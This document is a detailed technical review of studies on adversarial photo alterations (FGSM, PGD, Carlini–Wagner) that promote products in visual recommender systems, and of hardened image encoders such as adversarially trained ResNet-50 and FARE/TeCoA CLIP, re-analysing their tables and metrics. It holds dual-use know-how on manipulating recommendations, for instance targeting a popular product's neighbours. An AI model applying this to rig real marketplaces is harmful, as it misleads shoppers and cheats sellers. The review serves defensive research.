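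The attacker knows the extractor's weights, so the images used to attack the hardened networks were designed for them. PGD took ten steps, each a sixth of the budget, and Carlini–Wagner could take up to 1,000. The researchers saved the altered photos in a lossless format because JPEG compression can weaken an attack. Attacks on a marketplace that compresses every upload would probably be somewhat weaker.

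The researchers retrained each ranker for every altered set of photos. They took the settings for VBPR and AMR from earlier papers and did not tune the rankers. Those settings may not suit all three extractors equally well, since adversarial training can change the size of the features.

### Counting sandals in a list

The main measure is the category hit ratio. For user $u$ and a list of $K$ products, Anelli and colleagues define it as

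$$\text{CHR}_u@K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{chit}(u,k)$$

where $\text{chit}(u,k)$ is 1 if the product in place $k$ belongs to the attacked category and 0 otherwise. They average the result over all users.

This formula gives a ratio of at most 1, but the printed values reach 5.3 and grow with the length of the list. For the factorisation machine on clean Amazon Men photos, the value is 0.49 for lists of 20 and 1.20 for lists of 50, both about 2.4% of the places. The printed numbers therefore appear to be the average number of attacked products per list, without the division by $K$. Merra (2021) also reads them this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, the thesis that contains the later version of the study. He takes a value of 1.31 to mean that every top-20 list contains at least one suit, but an average doesn't guarantee that, because some users may see three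 suits and others none.

The second measure gives more weight to high places:

$$\text{nCDCG}_u@K = \frac{1}{\text{ICDCG}@K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{rel}(k)}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

$\text{rel}(k)$ is the relevance of the product in place $k$ if that product was attacked, and zero otherwise. The divisor is the same sum for a list that contains only attacked products, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If all attacked products have equal relevance, first place counts 4.4 times as much as twentieth. A top-20 list with one sandal then scores 0.14 if the sandal comes first and 0.03 if it comes last.

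The weighted scores are also evidence that the hit ratios are counts. Dividing VBPR's clean hit ratio of 0.64 by the 20 places gives 0.032, close to its weighted score of 0.029. Under the strongest gradient attack, the same division gives 0.079, and the weighted score is 0.078.

### Results on Amazon Men

The last three columns give the average number of sandals in a top-20 list. Feature loss is in thousandths, as in the study.

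| Extractor | Attack | Label success | Feature loss | Factorisation machine | VBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | – | – | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| | FGSM, 4 | 65% | 14.09 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| | FGSM, 8 | 87% | 36.32 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| | PGD, 4 | 97% | 36.88 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| | PGD, 8 | 100% | 134.99 | 0.50 | 1.57 | 2.13 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 89% | 20.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
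| Adversarially trained | None | – | – | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| | FGSM, 4 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| | FGSM, 8 | 24% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| | PGD, 4 | 18% | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| | PGD, 8 | 24% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 48% | 2.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Free adversarially trained | None | – | – | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| | FGSM, 4 | 15% | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
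| | FGSM, 8 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | PGD, 4 | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | PGD, 8 | 21% | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 42% | 1.91 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Adversarial training made the classifier much harder to fool. PGD at a budget of 8 caused the ordinary extractor to label every sandal photo "running shoe", but the adversarially trained one mislabeled only 24% that way. Feature loss fell from 135 to 0.28. In straight-line distance, the typical shift of a feature vector shrank from about 16.6 to 0.76, a factor of 22. The study doesn't give the length of the clean vectors, so some of that drop could come from the adversarially trained network producing smaller feature values overall.

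Sandals still became more common in VBPR's lists with the adversarially trained extractor, roughly doubling from 0.30 to 0.62. With the ordinary extractor, they rose from 0.64 to 1.57.

From these and the other data sets, Anelli and colleagues concluded that the size of the feature change predicts an attack's effect on recommendations, while the attack's success at changing labels does not. They also concluded that a hardened extractor does not guarantee that the recommender is protected, even when combined with AMR's own defence.

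### What predicts promotion

The Tradesy results are the best evidence for the first conclusion. With the ordinary extractor, three attacks changed the label of every suit photo, but their effects on VBPR were very different. VBPR's lists contained 0.41 suits before any attack, 0.45 after Carlini–Wagner, 1.26 after PGD at a budget of 4, and 1.70 after PGD at a budget of 8. Feature loss rose in the same order, from 26 to 53 to 176. Carlini–Wagner searches only for the smallest change that flips the label, so it can fool the classifier every time while shifting the features modestly.

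The second conclusion needs a qualification, because attacks with similar feature loss can affect VBPR differently. With the ordinary extractor on Amazon Men, the five attacks rank in the same order by feature loss as by effect on VBPR. But FGSM at a budget of 8 and PGD at a budget of 4 had almost the same feature loss, 36.3 and 36.9. VBPR's lists had 0.61 sandals after FGSM, slightly fewer than with clean photos, and 1.09 after PGD. PGD presumably moved the features in a direction that raises VBPR's scores.

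Feature loss also fails to predict an attack's effect on recommendations when comparing extractors. With the ordinary extractor, FGSM at a budget of 4 had a feature loss of 14 and lowered the number of sandals in VBPR's lists. With the adversarially trained extractor, its feature loss was about 430 times smaller, yet the number of sandals doubled.

### A ranker no better than chance

None of the attacks had much effect on the factorisation machine. Anelli and colleagues suggest that LightFM, the software they used for it, was not designed to handle 2,048 continuous image features.

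Their recall figures suggest a more basic problem with the factorisation machine, which ranked products in Amazon Men at about chance level. They held back each user's last interaction and measured recall at 20, the share of users whose top-20 list contains it. Twenty products drawn at random from 7,371 would contain it 0.27% of the time. The factorisation machine's recall was also 0.27% on clean photos with the ordinary extractor, and between 0.21% and 0.34% in the other runs they report. Its stability is therefore no evidence that hardening works or that the model itself is robust, because a seller gains little from changing a photo when the ranker makes no good use of photos.

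Because this ranker is nearly random, its clean lists give a rough count of the attacked products. Sandals made up 2.0% to 2.4% of those lists, which suggests that the catalogue had about 150 to 180 of them. The share was lower with the two hardened extractors. One likely reason is that Anelli and colleagues define the category as the photos that the extractor's own classifier labels as sandals. If they applied that definition separately to each extractor, the hit ratios for different extractors cover slightly different sets of products.

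### The same rise from very different attacks

The third conclusion depends mainly on VBPR, whose hit ratios rose with both hardened extractors. The rise hardly depended on the attack. With the adversarially trained extractor, Carlini–Wagner moved the image features about nine times as far as FGSM did at a budget of 4 (85 times the feature loss). Yet sandals gained 0.36 places in the top 20 after Carlini–Wagner and 0.30 after FGSM, and in lists of 50 they gained 0.64 after either attack.

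If the altered features caused the rise, a shift nine times as large should normally have had more effect. With the ordinary extractor, stronger PGD attacks did promote the sandals much further.

The Carlini–Wagner results are also odd. Averaged over the three data sets, the attack barely changed VBPR's hit ratio with the ordinary extractor. With the hardened extractors, Anelli and colleagues report an average increase of 69%, although the attack changed those features far less. Taken at face value, this would mean that hardening made VBPR more vulnerable to the attack.

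AMR doesn't fit the general conclusion well either. With the adversarially trained extractor on Amazon Men, its lists contained fewer sandals after every attack (0.43 or 0.44) than before (0.49), and the longer lists show no meaningful rise. With the free adversarially trained extractor, sandals rose from 0.11 to about 0.41, whichever attack was used. Anelli and colleagues nevertheless describe AMR as about as vulnerable as VBPR and report no added protection from combining the two defences.

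### Changes far beyond the attacked category

Anelli and colleagues also measured how well the recommenders served users overall. For Amazon Men, the table gives recall at 20 and the number of different products that appeared in at least one user's top-20 list. The results under attack are listed first for PGD at a budget of 8, then for Carlini–Wagner.

| Ranker | Extractor | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Products shown, clean | Products shown, attacked |
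|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | Ordinary | 0.0127 | 0.0126 / 0.0132 | 1,954 | 1,951 / 1,925 |
| VBPR | Adversarially trained | 0.0193 | 0.0129 / 0.0124 | 1,826 | 1,990 / 1,956 |
| VBPR | Free adversarially trained | 0.0236 | 0.0129 / 0.0123 | 1,184 | 1,900 / 1,992 |
| AMR | Ordinary | 0.0330 | 0.0316 / 0.0333 | 1,586 | 1,716 / 1,488 |
| AMR | Adversarially trained | 0.0312 | 0.0332 / 0.0327 | 224 | 1,496 / 1,429 |
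| AMR | Free adversarially trained | 0.0317 | 0.0331 / 0.0325 | 402 | 1,420 / 1,425 |

With the ordinary extractor, the attacks left both measures almost unchanged, which makes sense because the attacker altered only about 2% of the photos. With the hardened extractors, VBPR lost between a third and a half of its recall, although the altered photos' features had barely changed. The extra sandals took up only about a third of one place in a list of 20, so they can't have pushed out enough good recommendations to explain this loss.

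The change in AMR's coverage is even harder to attribute to the attack. With the adversarially trained extractor and clean photos, AMR recommended only 224 different products to 24,379 users. After the attack it recommended more than 1,400. Anelli and colleagues suggest that altered images add randomness and so help rarely shown products, including products similar to the attacked ones. But the attacker changed fewer than 200 photos, and the changes had little effect on the extractor's features, yet about 1,200 more products appeared. If added randomness were the cause, coverage should also have risen with the ordinary extractor, whose features moved further under both attacks (about 22 times as far under PGD), but it stayed about the same.

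The clean runs with hardened extractors stand out. Once the photos are altered, VBPR has almost the same recall and coverage with all three extractors. The hit ratios show a similar pattern, with 0.56 to 0.67 sandals per list in the attacked runs with hardened extractors and 0.64 in the clean run with the ordinary one.

### Retraining, chance or a mismatch

Retraining could explain part of the rise in sandals. If an attack moves all the sandals' features in a similar direction, the new ranker may learn to treat that direction as a sign of a sandal and give it a large weight, even when the shift is small. This could happen without the label changing, and the test-time design would miss it. But it doesn't explain why recall fell so much for the whole catalogue when about 98% of the photos were unchanged.

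Variation between training runs is also an unlikely cause. The five attacked VBPR runs with the adversarially trained extractor had a standard deviation of 0.026 sandals per list. The clean run was 0.32 below their average, or about 12 standard deviations.

A mismatch between the clean and attacked runs fits the numbers better. The researchers may have trained the two sets of models with different settings. Or the attacked runs may have combined features of the altered sandals from the hardened network with features of all other products from the ordinary network, which would explain why recall and coverage look like those of the ordinary extractor. Both explanations are guesses based on the results, and neither the preprint nor the thesis shows that either happened. *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues,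 2021), the conference version, gives an address for the code and data, so another group could check by running the unaltered photos through the attack pipeline.

If the proper baseline for VBPR with a hardened extractor is 0.30 sandals per list, the attacks doubled the category's exposure, but if it is about 0.6, they had almost no effect. The claim that hardened features can nearly double VBPR's recall, from 0.0127 to 0.0236, is also in doubt because it is based on the same clean runs.

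Another comparison uses only the attacked runs. Under PGD at a budget of 8, VBPR's lists contained 1.57 sandals with the ordinary extractor and 0.62 with the adversarially trained one. For AMR the numbers were 2.13 and 0.43. A shop facing this attack would therefore have shown far fewer of the promoted products with the adversarially trained extractor. This comparison holds only if the attacked runs with that extractor used its features for the whole catalogue.

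### The later version

Chapter 5 of Merra's thesis covers the same work as the conference paper and adds two recommenders. Attentive Collaborative Filtering (ACF) uses a grid of features from different regions of each photo. DVBPR trains its own image network together with the ranker. The main results use only a budget of 4, because the researchers had hardened the networks at that budget.

The rest of the procedure, including the retraining, is the same. For the three original recommenders, the hit ratios on Amazon Men are within a few per cent of the preprint's, and most of the rank-weighted scores are identical to four decimal places. The group probably re-evaluated the same trained models and did not run new clean baselines.

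Each cell in the following table gives the number of attacked products in a top-20 list before the attack, then the range of that number after the FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks.

| Data set | Ranker | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Free adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | VBPR | 0.65 → 0.58–1.15 | 0.31 → 0.62–0.69 | 0.38 → 0.59–0.66 |
| | AMR | 0.39 → 0.33–0.84 | 0.50 → 0.44–0.45 | 0.11 → 0.42–0.45 |
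| | ACF | 0.56 → 0.56–0.57 | 0.36 → 0.37–0.38 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Women | VBPR | 0.45 → 0.39–0.95 | 0.52 → 0.62–0.65 | 0.35 → 0.59–0.64 |
| | AMR | 0.99 → 1.27–1.42 | 0.86 → 0.67–0.74 | 0.52 → 0.47–0.51 |
| | ACF | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.43 → 0.47–0.48 |
| Tradesy | VBPR | 0.42 → 0.46–1.31 | 0.30 → 0.45–0.52 | 0.32 → 0.53–0.58 |
| | AMR | 0.37 → 0.44–1.08 | 0.16 → 0.35–0.37 | 0.22 → 0.37–0.41 |
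| | ACF | 0.37 → 0.37–0.38 | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.45 → 0.46 |

VBPR's lists contained more of the attacked products with both hardened extractors on all three data sets. AMR's lists did so in only three of six cases. On Amazon Women, where every attack had succeeded with the ordinary extractor, both hardened extractors kept the attacked category from rising in AMR's lists. However, top-20 lists may not show all the damage. Merra found that in lists of 100 on Amazon Women, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised AMR's hit ratio by about 22% with the adversarially trained extractor.

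On Amazon Men, VBPR's overall recall again fell sharply with the hardened extractors. Merra reports an average loss over the three attacks of 45% with adversarial training and 31% with the free variant. In the preprint, the free variant has the larger loss, so the figures may be swapped in one of the two versions.

A mismatch between the clean and attacked runs is a less likely explanation for the Tradesy results. VBPR's recall there rose by 4.5% with one hardened extractor and fell by 1.2% with the other, so there is no sign in recall that the runs differed in some way other than the attack. The number of suits per list still rose, from 0.30 to about 0.5 with adversarial training and from 0.32 to between 0.53 and 0.58 with the other extractor. These results are the study's best evidence that products can gain exposure despite a hardened extractor. But here too, the size of the feature shift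 made no clear difference. With adversarial training, FGSM and PGD had nearly the same feature loss and led to 0.52 and 0.45 suits per list. Carlini–Wagner had a feature loss almost 70 times as large and led to 0.49.

Merra marks most of the changes for VBPR as statistically significant, but with thousands of users, even a small difference can be significant. The test also does not show whether a second clean training run would have produced the same baseline, and neither the preprint nor the thesis reports repeated runs.

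None of the attacks had much effect on ACF, even with the ordinary extractor. Merra attributes this to ACF's more detailed image features and its use of each user's past items. ACF's scoring formula suggests a simpler reason. ACF scores item $i$ for user $u$ as $(p_u+v_u)^{\top}q_i$, where $v_u$ depends on the photos of items the user has already chosen and $q_i$ is the item's latent vector. Altering a photo of a sandal therefore changes how ACF represents users who chose that sandal, but the photo does not directly enter the sandal's score. If this reading is right, ACF's stability is little evidence of whether hardened extractors protect a recommender.

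DVBPR had no adversarially trained version, and the attacker had to make the images on ResNet-50 and rely on them also working on DVBPR's own network. Most attacks did not raise the category's exposure, although Carlini–Wagner increased it by about 16% on Amazon Women.

Merra also estimated how visible the alterations were with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to predict how different two pictures look to people. The values were low for all attacks, but he warns that a low average for a hardened network can mean that the attack failed on most photos. FGSM images for Amazon Men at a budget of 8, however, scored 34% higher with the adversarially trained network than with the ordinary one. An attacker may have to make more noticeable changes to get past the defence, which would make the photos easier for staff to spot.

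The wording of the conclusion became milder over time. The preprint's title includes the word "inefficacy". In the thesis defence slides, Merra wrote that the hardening strategies "have partially reduced the impact of adversarial attacks", but still called for new defences. The partial reduction is clear for PGD, by far the most effective attack on VBPR with the ordinary extractor.

### No attack aimed at the ranking

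All the attacks in the preprint and in chapter 5 of the thesis try to change the label. The conference paper's abstract also describes attacks on the image networks. None of these versions reports an attack on a hardened extractor that tries to raise an item's score or copy a popular product's features.

In the next chapter of the thesis, Merra does use attacks aimed at rankings, but tests a different defence against them, a network that removes the alterations from a photo before the extractor receives it. Merra, Anelli and Di Noia (2023) continued with that approach. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) still described research on defending these recommenders as limited, and named only the work on AMR and the Bari study before presenting its own defence.

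This gap limits what a shop can learn from the feature-loss figures. With the adversarially trained extractor on Amazon Men, the typical shift, measured as a straight-line distance, ranged from 0.26 for the weakest attack to 2.4 for Carlini–Wagner. An attack aimed at the ranking might produce a longer shift, or one of the same length that raises an item's score more under VBPR's weights.

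## Similarity-based recommenders, and encoders trained to keep features stable

In one test, adversarial training on labels stopped nearly every attack on a recommender that ranks products only by how similar their photos look, like the "similar items" row on a product page. This training should be less effective against attacks that target the image network's features than against those that target its labels, yet it still protected a recommender that relies on those features.

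### Getting a product listed beside another

A similarity-based recommender takes the product a shopper is viewing and lists the products whose feature vectors are nearest to it. It uses no user data and no trained ranker, so every shopper viewing that product sees the same list. A seller would want their item to appear beside a product that many people view.

Normann's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Image-Based Recommendation Systems using Deep Neural Networks* (2020), covers two defences, adversarial training and curriculum adversarial training. In the second, the training attacks start weak and get stronger. Normann's public code runs FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on whichever trained network the user names, so it can attack a hardened network directly.

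Komal's (2022) master's thesis at the National College of Ireland, *A Deep Learning Visual Content Based Recommender System to Defend Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same three attacks and two defences. The pictures came from DeepFashion, a public collection of 800,000 labelled clothing images. Komal further trained MobileNetV2, a small network already trained on ImageNet, to predict each garment's category and texture. The network produces 1,280 features per picture. The ranker compares pictures by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors, not on their lengths.

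Each trial pairs an item $A$, which the attacker wants to promote, with a target product $T$. The attacker has full access to the network and alters the photo of $A$ to bring its features closer to those of $T$. The attack succeeds if $A$ then ranks third or better among the target's neighbours. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\text{rank}(F(A_i+\delta_i),F(T_i))\le 3\}$$

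where $F$ is the feature extractor and $\delta_i$ is the change to the photo.

Komal's adversarial training used a different objective, training the network on pictures altered to make it mistake the garment's category and texture. The experiment therefore tests whether training a network to resist misclassification also protects a ranking against an attack on the features.

The table shows category accuracy on clean pictures and attack success rates at a budget of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this budget is about 13 on the 0–255 scale, which is more than Anelli and colleagues allowed their attacker.

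| Training | Category accuracy, clean | FGSM | PGD, 128 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.25% | 0.07% | 98.32% | 99.70% |
| Adversarial | 56.06% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| Curriculum adversarial | 62.29% | 0.00% | 14.89% | 32.80% |

Komal used 10,000 random pairs for FGSM and PGD and 1,000 for Carlini–Wagner. PGD therefore succeeded on about seven pairs against the adversarially trained network, and Carlini–Wagner on three.

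FGSM failed even against the ordinary network. Its success rate fell from 0.27% to 0.07% as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.05, presumably because one large step overshoots. Third place beside one particular product is a small target, which an attack needs many small corrections to reach. A shop that tested only with FGSM would have concluded that it needed no defence.

Under attack, the ordinary network classified 0.02% of images correctly, the curriculum-trained network 27.45%, and the adversarially trained network 48.71%. The adversarially trained network also protected the ranking best, and the ordinary network protected it least.

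The curriculum method probably did worse because its training attacks were weaker. Komal limited them to eight PGD steps and a budget of 0.03, then tested the network with up to 1,000 steps at 0.05. At a budget of 0.3, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against the curriculum-trained network 99.5% of the time. Against the network given standard adversarial training, attacks began to succeed more often at budgets of 0.1 and above, where Komal expects users to notice the damage to the image.

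Komal doesn't state outright whether the attacker made new images for each hardened network. If the attacker only reused images made for the ordinary network, most would fail on any other network, robust or not. The 32.8% success rate against the curriculum-trained network suggests that the attacker did make new images, since reused ones would rarely hit such a small target. The attacker probably did the same for the adversarially trained network.

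### How much weight the theses can bear

A master's thesis is marked by examiners but doesn't go through peer review at a journal or conference. Komal's is 13 pages long and reports no repeated training runs. It also contains small errors, such as listing $L_1$ instead of the original paper's $L_2$ among the three Carlini–Wagner attacks. The two theses share attacks, defences and some training settings, so they shouldn't count as two independent tests.

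A fall from nearly 100% success to less than 1% is too large to be due to chance or a minor mistake. Komal's result is reasonable evidence that hardening on labels can protect a nearest-neighbour ranking, but relying on the exact rates would be unwise.

The experiment's design probably makes the defence look better than it would in a shop. Komal paired items at random, so most attackers had to make a garment's features resemble those of a quite different item. A real seller would choose a popular product that already resembles their own, and would need to change the features less.

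Komal's thesis also measures the harm from hardening only as lost classification accuracy. It doesn't measure whether the hardened network still lists sensible neighbours, which matters because a network that listed poor neighbours for every garment could also be difficult to attack.

Komal hardened a network on images of clothes, whereas the Bari study used networks hardened on ImageNet. This gave Komal's network an advantage, so part of the difference in results may come from the training images rather than the type of ranker.

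### Two ways to harden CLIP

Later research hardened larger networks that many systems share. The most common starting point is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, trained together so that a picture's features are close to those of its caption. CLIP can therefore classify pictures without further training. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a sandal", and CLIP picks the description whose features make the smallest angle with the picture's.

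Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, compared two ways to harden the image encoder. Mao and colleagues had proposed the first, TeCoA, in 2023. It applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's own classifier. For a picture $x$ with correct class $y$ and class descriptions $t_k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\ln\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

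Schlarmann and colleagues proposed the second method, FARE, which uses no labels:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays fixed. The attack searches for the altered picture whose features lie furthest from the clean picture's original features, and training pulls those features back toward the original ones. FARE is therefore meant to make the features resist attack while keeping them close to those that existing systems already use. FARE needs no labels, so a shop could train it on its own product photos.

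A ranker needs a limit on how far any permitted alteration can move the whole feature vector, and FARE comes close to guaranteeing one. If the loss for a picture is $L$, the FARE-trained encoder keeps the altered picture's features within $\sqrt{L}$ of the original encoder's features for the clean picture. The same limit applies to the FARE-trained encoder's features for the clean picture, because leaving the picture unchanged is a permitted alteration. The FARE-trained encoder's features for the clean and altered pictures are therefore at most $2\sqrt{L}$ apart. In practice the limit is only approximate, because PGD may miss the worst alteration, and new pictures may have a larger loss than the training pictures.

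TeCoA gives no such limit. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it is trained using descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so it may distort features that matter for other classes. They also note that its training loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so the length of the feature vector can change freely. A change in length affects VBPR but not a ranker that uses cosine distance.

TeCoA should still leave fewer directions unprotected than adversarial training does in ResNet-50, which has more features than classes. One of CLIP's encoders, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, outputs only 640 features. With 1,000 class descriptions, TeCoA can in principle respond to movement in every direction of that space, except changes in the feature vector's length.

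Either method takes little compute by the standards of large networks. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

### How far the features moved

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the features of 500 ImageNet pictures before and after an attack that tried to push the features as far as possible from the original CLIP features. The attack had a budget of 4, the same as in training. The table gives typical straight-line distances, calculated as the square roots of the mean squared distances they reported.

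| Encoder | Distance from original CLIP features, clean picture | Distance under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| FARE | 6.9 | 9.0 |

They conclude that FARE's features are the most stable. That is correct for a shop that wants to replace its encoder but keep its existing ranker, because the ranker was built on the original features. TeCoA would disrupt such a ranker even without an attack.

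A shop that trains a new ranker on the hardened features needs a different measurement, the distance between the hardened encoder's own features for the clean and the altered picture. The reported figures only give a range for this distance. For FARE it is about 2 to 16, at most about half of the original encoder's 30, and for TeCoA it is about 1 to 35. The figures therefore don't show which method gives steadier features once a shop has recomputed the features for its whole catalogue.

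### Similarity and image retrieval under attack

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested the hardened encoders on tasks that compare pictures by the angle between their feature vectors. Komal's ranker compares pictures the same way, but the tests used ordinary photographs, synthetic images and landmarks instead of clothes. The results below are for the ConvNeXt-B version, which was not trained further for any of the tasks.

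| Test | Attack budget | Original CLIP: clean / attacked | TeCoA: clean / attacked | FARE: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS, similarity of whole pictures | 4 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 81.9 | 90.6 / 74.3 |
| BAPPS, similarity of distorted patches | 4 | 68.2 / 0.0 | 74.1 / 26.8 | 74.0 / 19.0 |
| Photos of the same Oxford landmark | 4 | 44.7 / 0.9 | 34.1 / 32.1 | 42.2 / 33.4 |
| Photos of the same Paris landmark | 4 | 74.6 / 2.4 | 58.8 / 57.4 | 64.1 / 58.6 |
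| Detection of unsafe pictures | 8 | 91.6 / 4.2 | 79.0 / 70.4 | 92.2 / 75.0 |

The landmark rows give mean average precision on the easier of two sets of queries. This score is out of 100 and is highest when all the correct photos come first in the list. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

NIGHTS and BAPPS test whether a model agrees with people about which of two pictures looks more like a third. Guessing would score 50%. Both forms of hardening made CLIP agree with people more often on clean pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training strengthens features that are meaningful to people and suppresses those that aren't. A shop that recommends products by visual similarity would benefit from this closer agreement even if nobody attacked it.

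The hardened encoders did far worse on BAPPS under attack, with accuracy well below chance. BAPPS compares small image patches that differ only in their distortions, so the right and wrong answers are often close together, and a small shift in the features is enough to swap them. A large shop has the same problem when its recommender must pick three sandals from hundreds of similar ones.

In the landmark tests, the attacker altered the query photo to move its features as far as possible in any direction. The original encoder failed almost completely. FARE kept 79% of its clean score on Oxford and 91% on Paris, and TeCoA kept 94% and 98%. TeCoA's features seem at least as steady as FARE's when only the angle between features counts. FARE still scored higher in absolute terms because TeCoA had lost more of the information needed to recognise a landmark.

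The test with unsafe pictures is the most similar to item promotion. The detector compares a new picture with 1,500 labelled ones and gives it the label of its nearest neighbour. Croce and colleagues altered each unsafe picture to bring its features closer to those of 16 safe pictures, much as a seller might copy the features of a popular product. With the original encoder, 89.0% of the altered pictures were nearest to a safe picture. FARE reduced this to 18.6%, even though the attack budget was twice the one used in training.

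Attacks in the opposite direction, from safe pictures to unsafe ones, worked better. With FARE, 34.2% of the pictures reached the target class, compared with 7.2% before the attack. That rate would be useful to a seller with many listings.

The attackers in these tests knew the encoder but not the 1,500 labelled pictures. A seller can usually see every photo in the shop's catalogue and could target the exact neighbours of a popular product. Croce and colleagues showed how much such knowledge can matter with another detector, a small classifier on top of ordinary CLIP features. The detector still recognised 28.2% of unsafe pictures under a budget-8 attack on the features alone, but none when the attacker could also optimise through the classifier.

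The results on NIGHTS are unlikely to come from a weak attack. When Croce and colleagues raised the number of attack steps against the FARE encoder from 100 to 1,000, its accuracy stayed at 74.3%, and an additional attack that doesn't use gradients found no more failures.

Further training on clean pictures didn't remove the protection. Croce and colleagues adapted the hardened FARE encoder to NIGHTS with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network's layers and leaves the original weights fixed. Accuracy under attack on NIGHTS rose from 74.3% to 85.6%. In the earlier transfer experiments, by contrast, retraining a whole network on clean pictures often destroyed its robustness. The adapted encoder was less useful elsewhere, though, and its clean score on the Oxford landmarks fell from 42.2 to 34.6.

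### The cost on unaltered pictures

The gain on clean similarity tests does not extend to classifying clean pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues tested a larger version of CLIP on 13 image datasets not used in the hardening. Average accuracy on clean pictures fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE and 54.2% with TeCoA. Under attack at a budget of 4, average accuracy was 32.4% with FARE, 31.9% with TeCoA and 0% with the original encoder.

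The average hides large differences between tasks. The table compares one dataset of ten broad classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, with three datasets that require finer distinctions.

| Task | Original CLIP, clean | TeCoA: clean / attacked | FARE: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten broad classes (STL-10) | 99.3% | 93.4% / 74.3% | 96.0% / 74.4% |
| Models of car | 77.9% | 37.9% / 8.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% |
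| Kinds of flower | 79.2% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.1% / 12.5% |
| Models of aircraft | 31.8% | 11.8% / 2.1% | 22.0% / 2.6% |

Hardening lowered accuracy only slightly on the broad classes and protected them well. When the task was to tell apart types of car, flower or aircraft, it lowered accuracy much more and gave much less protection. Recommending one sandal over another is more like telling car models apart than telling an aeroplane from a cat, so a shop's hardened encoder may still separate sandals from running shoes under attack but fail to separate one sandal from another.

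A lower training budget reduces the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. FARE trained at a budget of 2 averaged 67.0% accuracy on them, but its accuracy under a budget-4 attack was 20.5%, compared with 32.4% for the version trained at 4.

### Why similarity rankings may gain more

A similarity ranker uses distances between feature vectors directly, so a limit on the feature shift is also a limit on how far a product can move towards another. Rescale every feature vector to length one, and let $d(A,T)$ be the distance between a product $A$ and a target $T$. Let $d_K(T)$ be the distance from the target to its $K$-th nearest neighbour. If no permitted alteration moves the rescaled features of $A$ by more than $s$, and the other photos stay the same, $A$ cannot enter the target's top $K$ while

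$$s < d(A,T)-d_K(T)$$

Suppose a recommender lists the three items nearest to a popular sandal. The third is 0.30 away, and a seller's boot is 0.70 away. The boot's features have to move by at least 0.40 to get it on the list, so an encoder that limits the shift to 0.25 keeps it off. The same limit would not stop another sandal that starts 0.45 away, because its features have to move only 0.15.

The shop can calculate all these distances from its catalogue. In VBPR, by contrast, the effect of a feature shift also depends on each user's learned weights.

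A made-up example with two features shows how those weights can make a small shift matter. The first feature differs by about 1.0 between one sandal and another, and the second by only 0.05. Hardening has limited the attacker to a shift of 0.1 in either. The second feature barely affects a similarity ranker, because differences in the first dominate the distance. But if the second feature represents a type of buckle that some shoppers love, VBPR can learn a large weight for it. An attacker can then shift a sandal's second feature by twice the usual difference between sandals. This makes VBPR much easier to manipulate than the similarity ranker, even with an equally stable encoder.

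A recommender can be personalised and still limit how much an altered image changes its scores. For example, a shop could score each product by its average cosine similarity to the items a user has already bought. An alteration that moves the product's rescaled features by $s$ could then change no user's score by more than $s$, because the average of unit vectors has length at most one. This is the same limit as for a plain similarity ranker, but the shop would give up VBPR's ability to learn which visual details lead to purchases.

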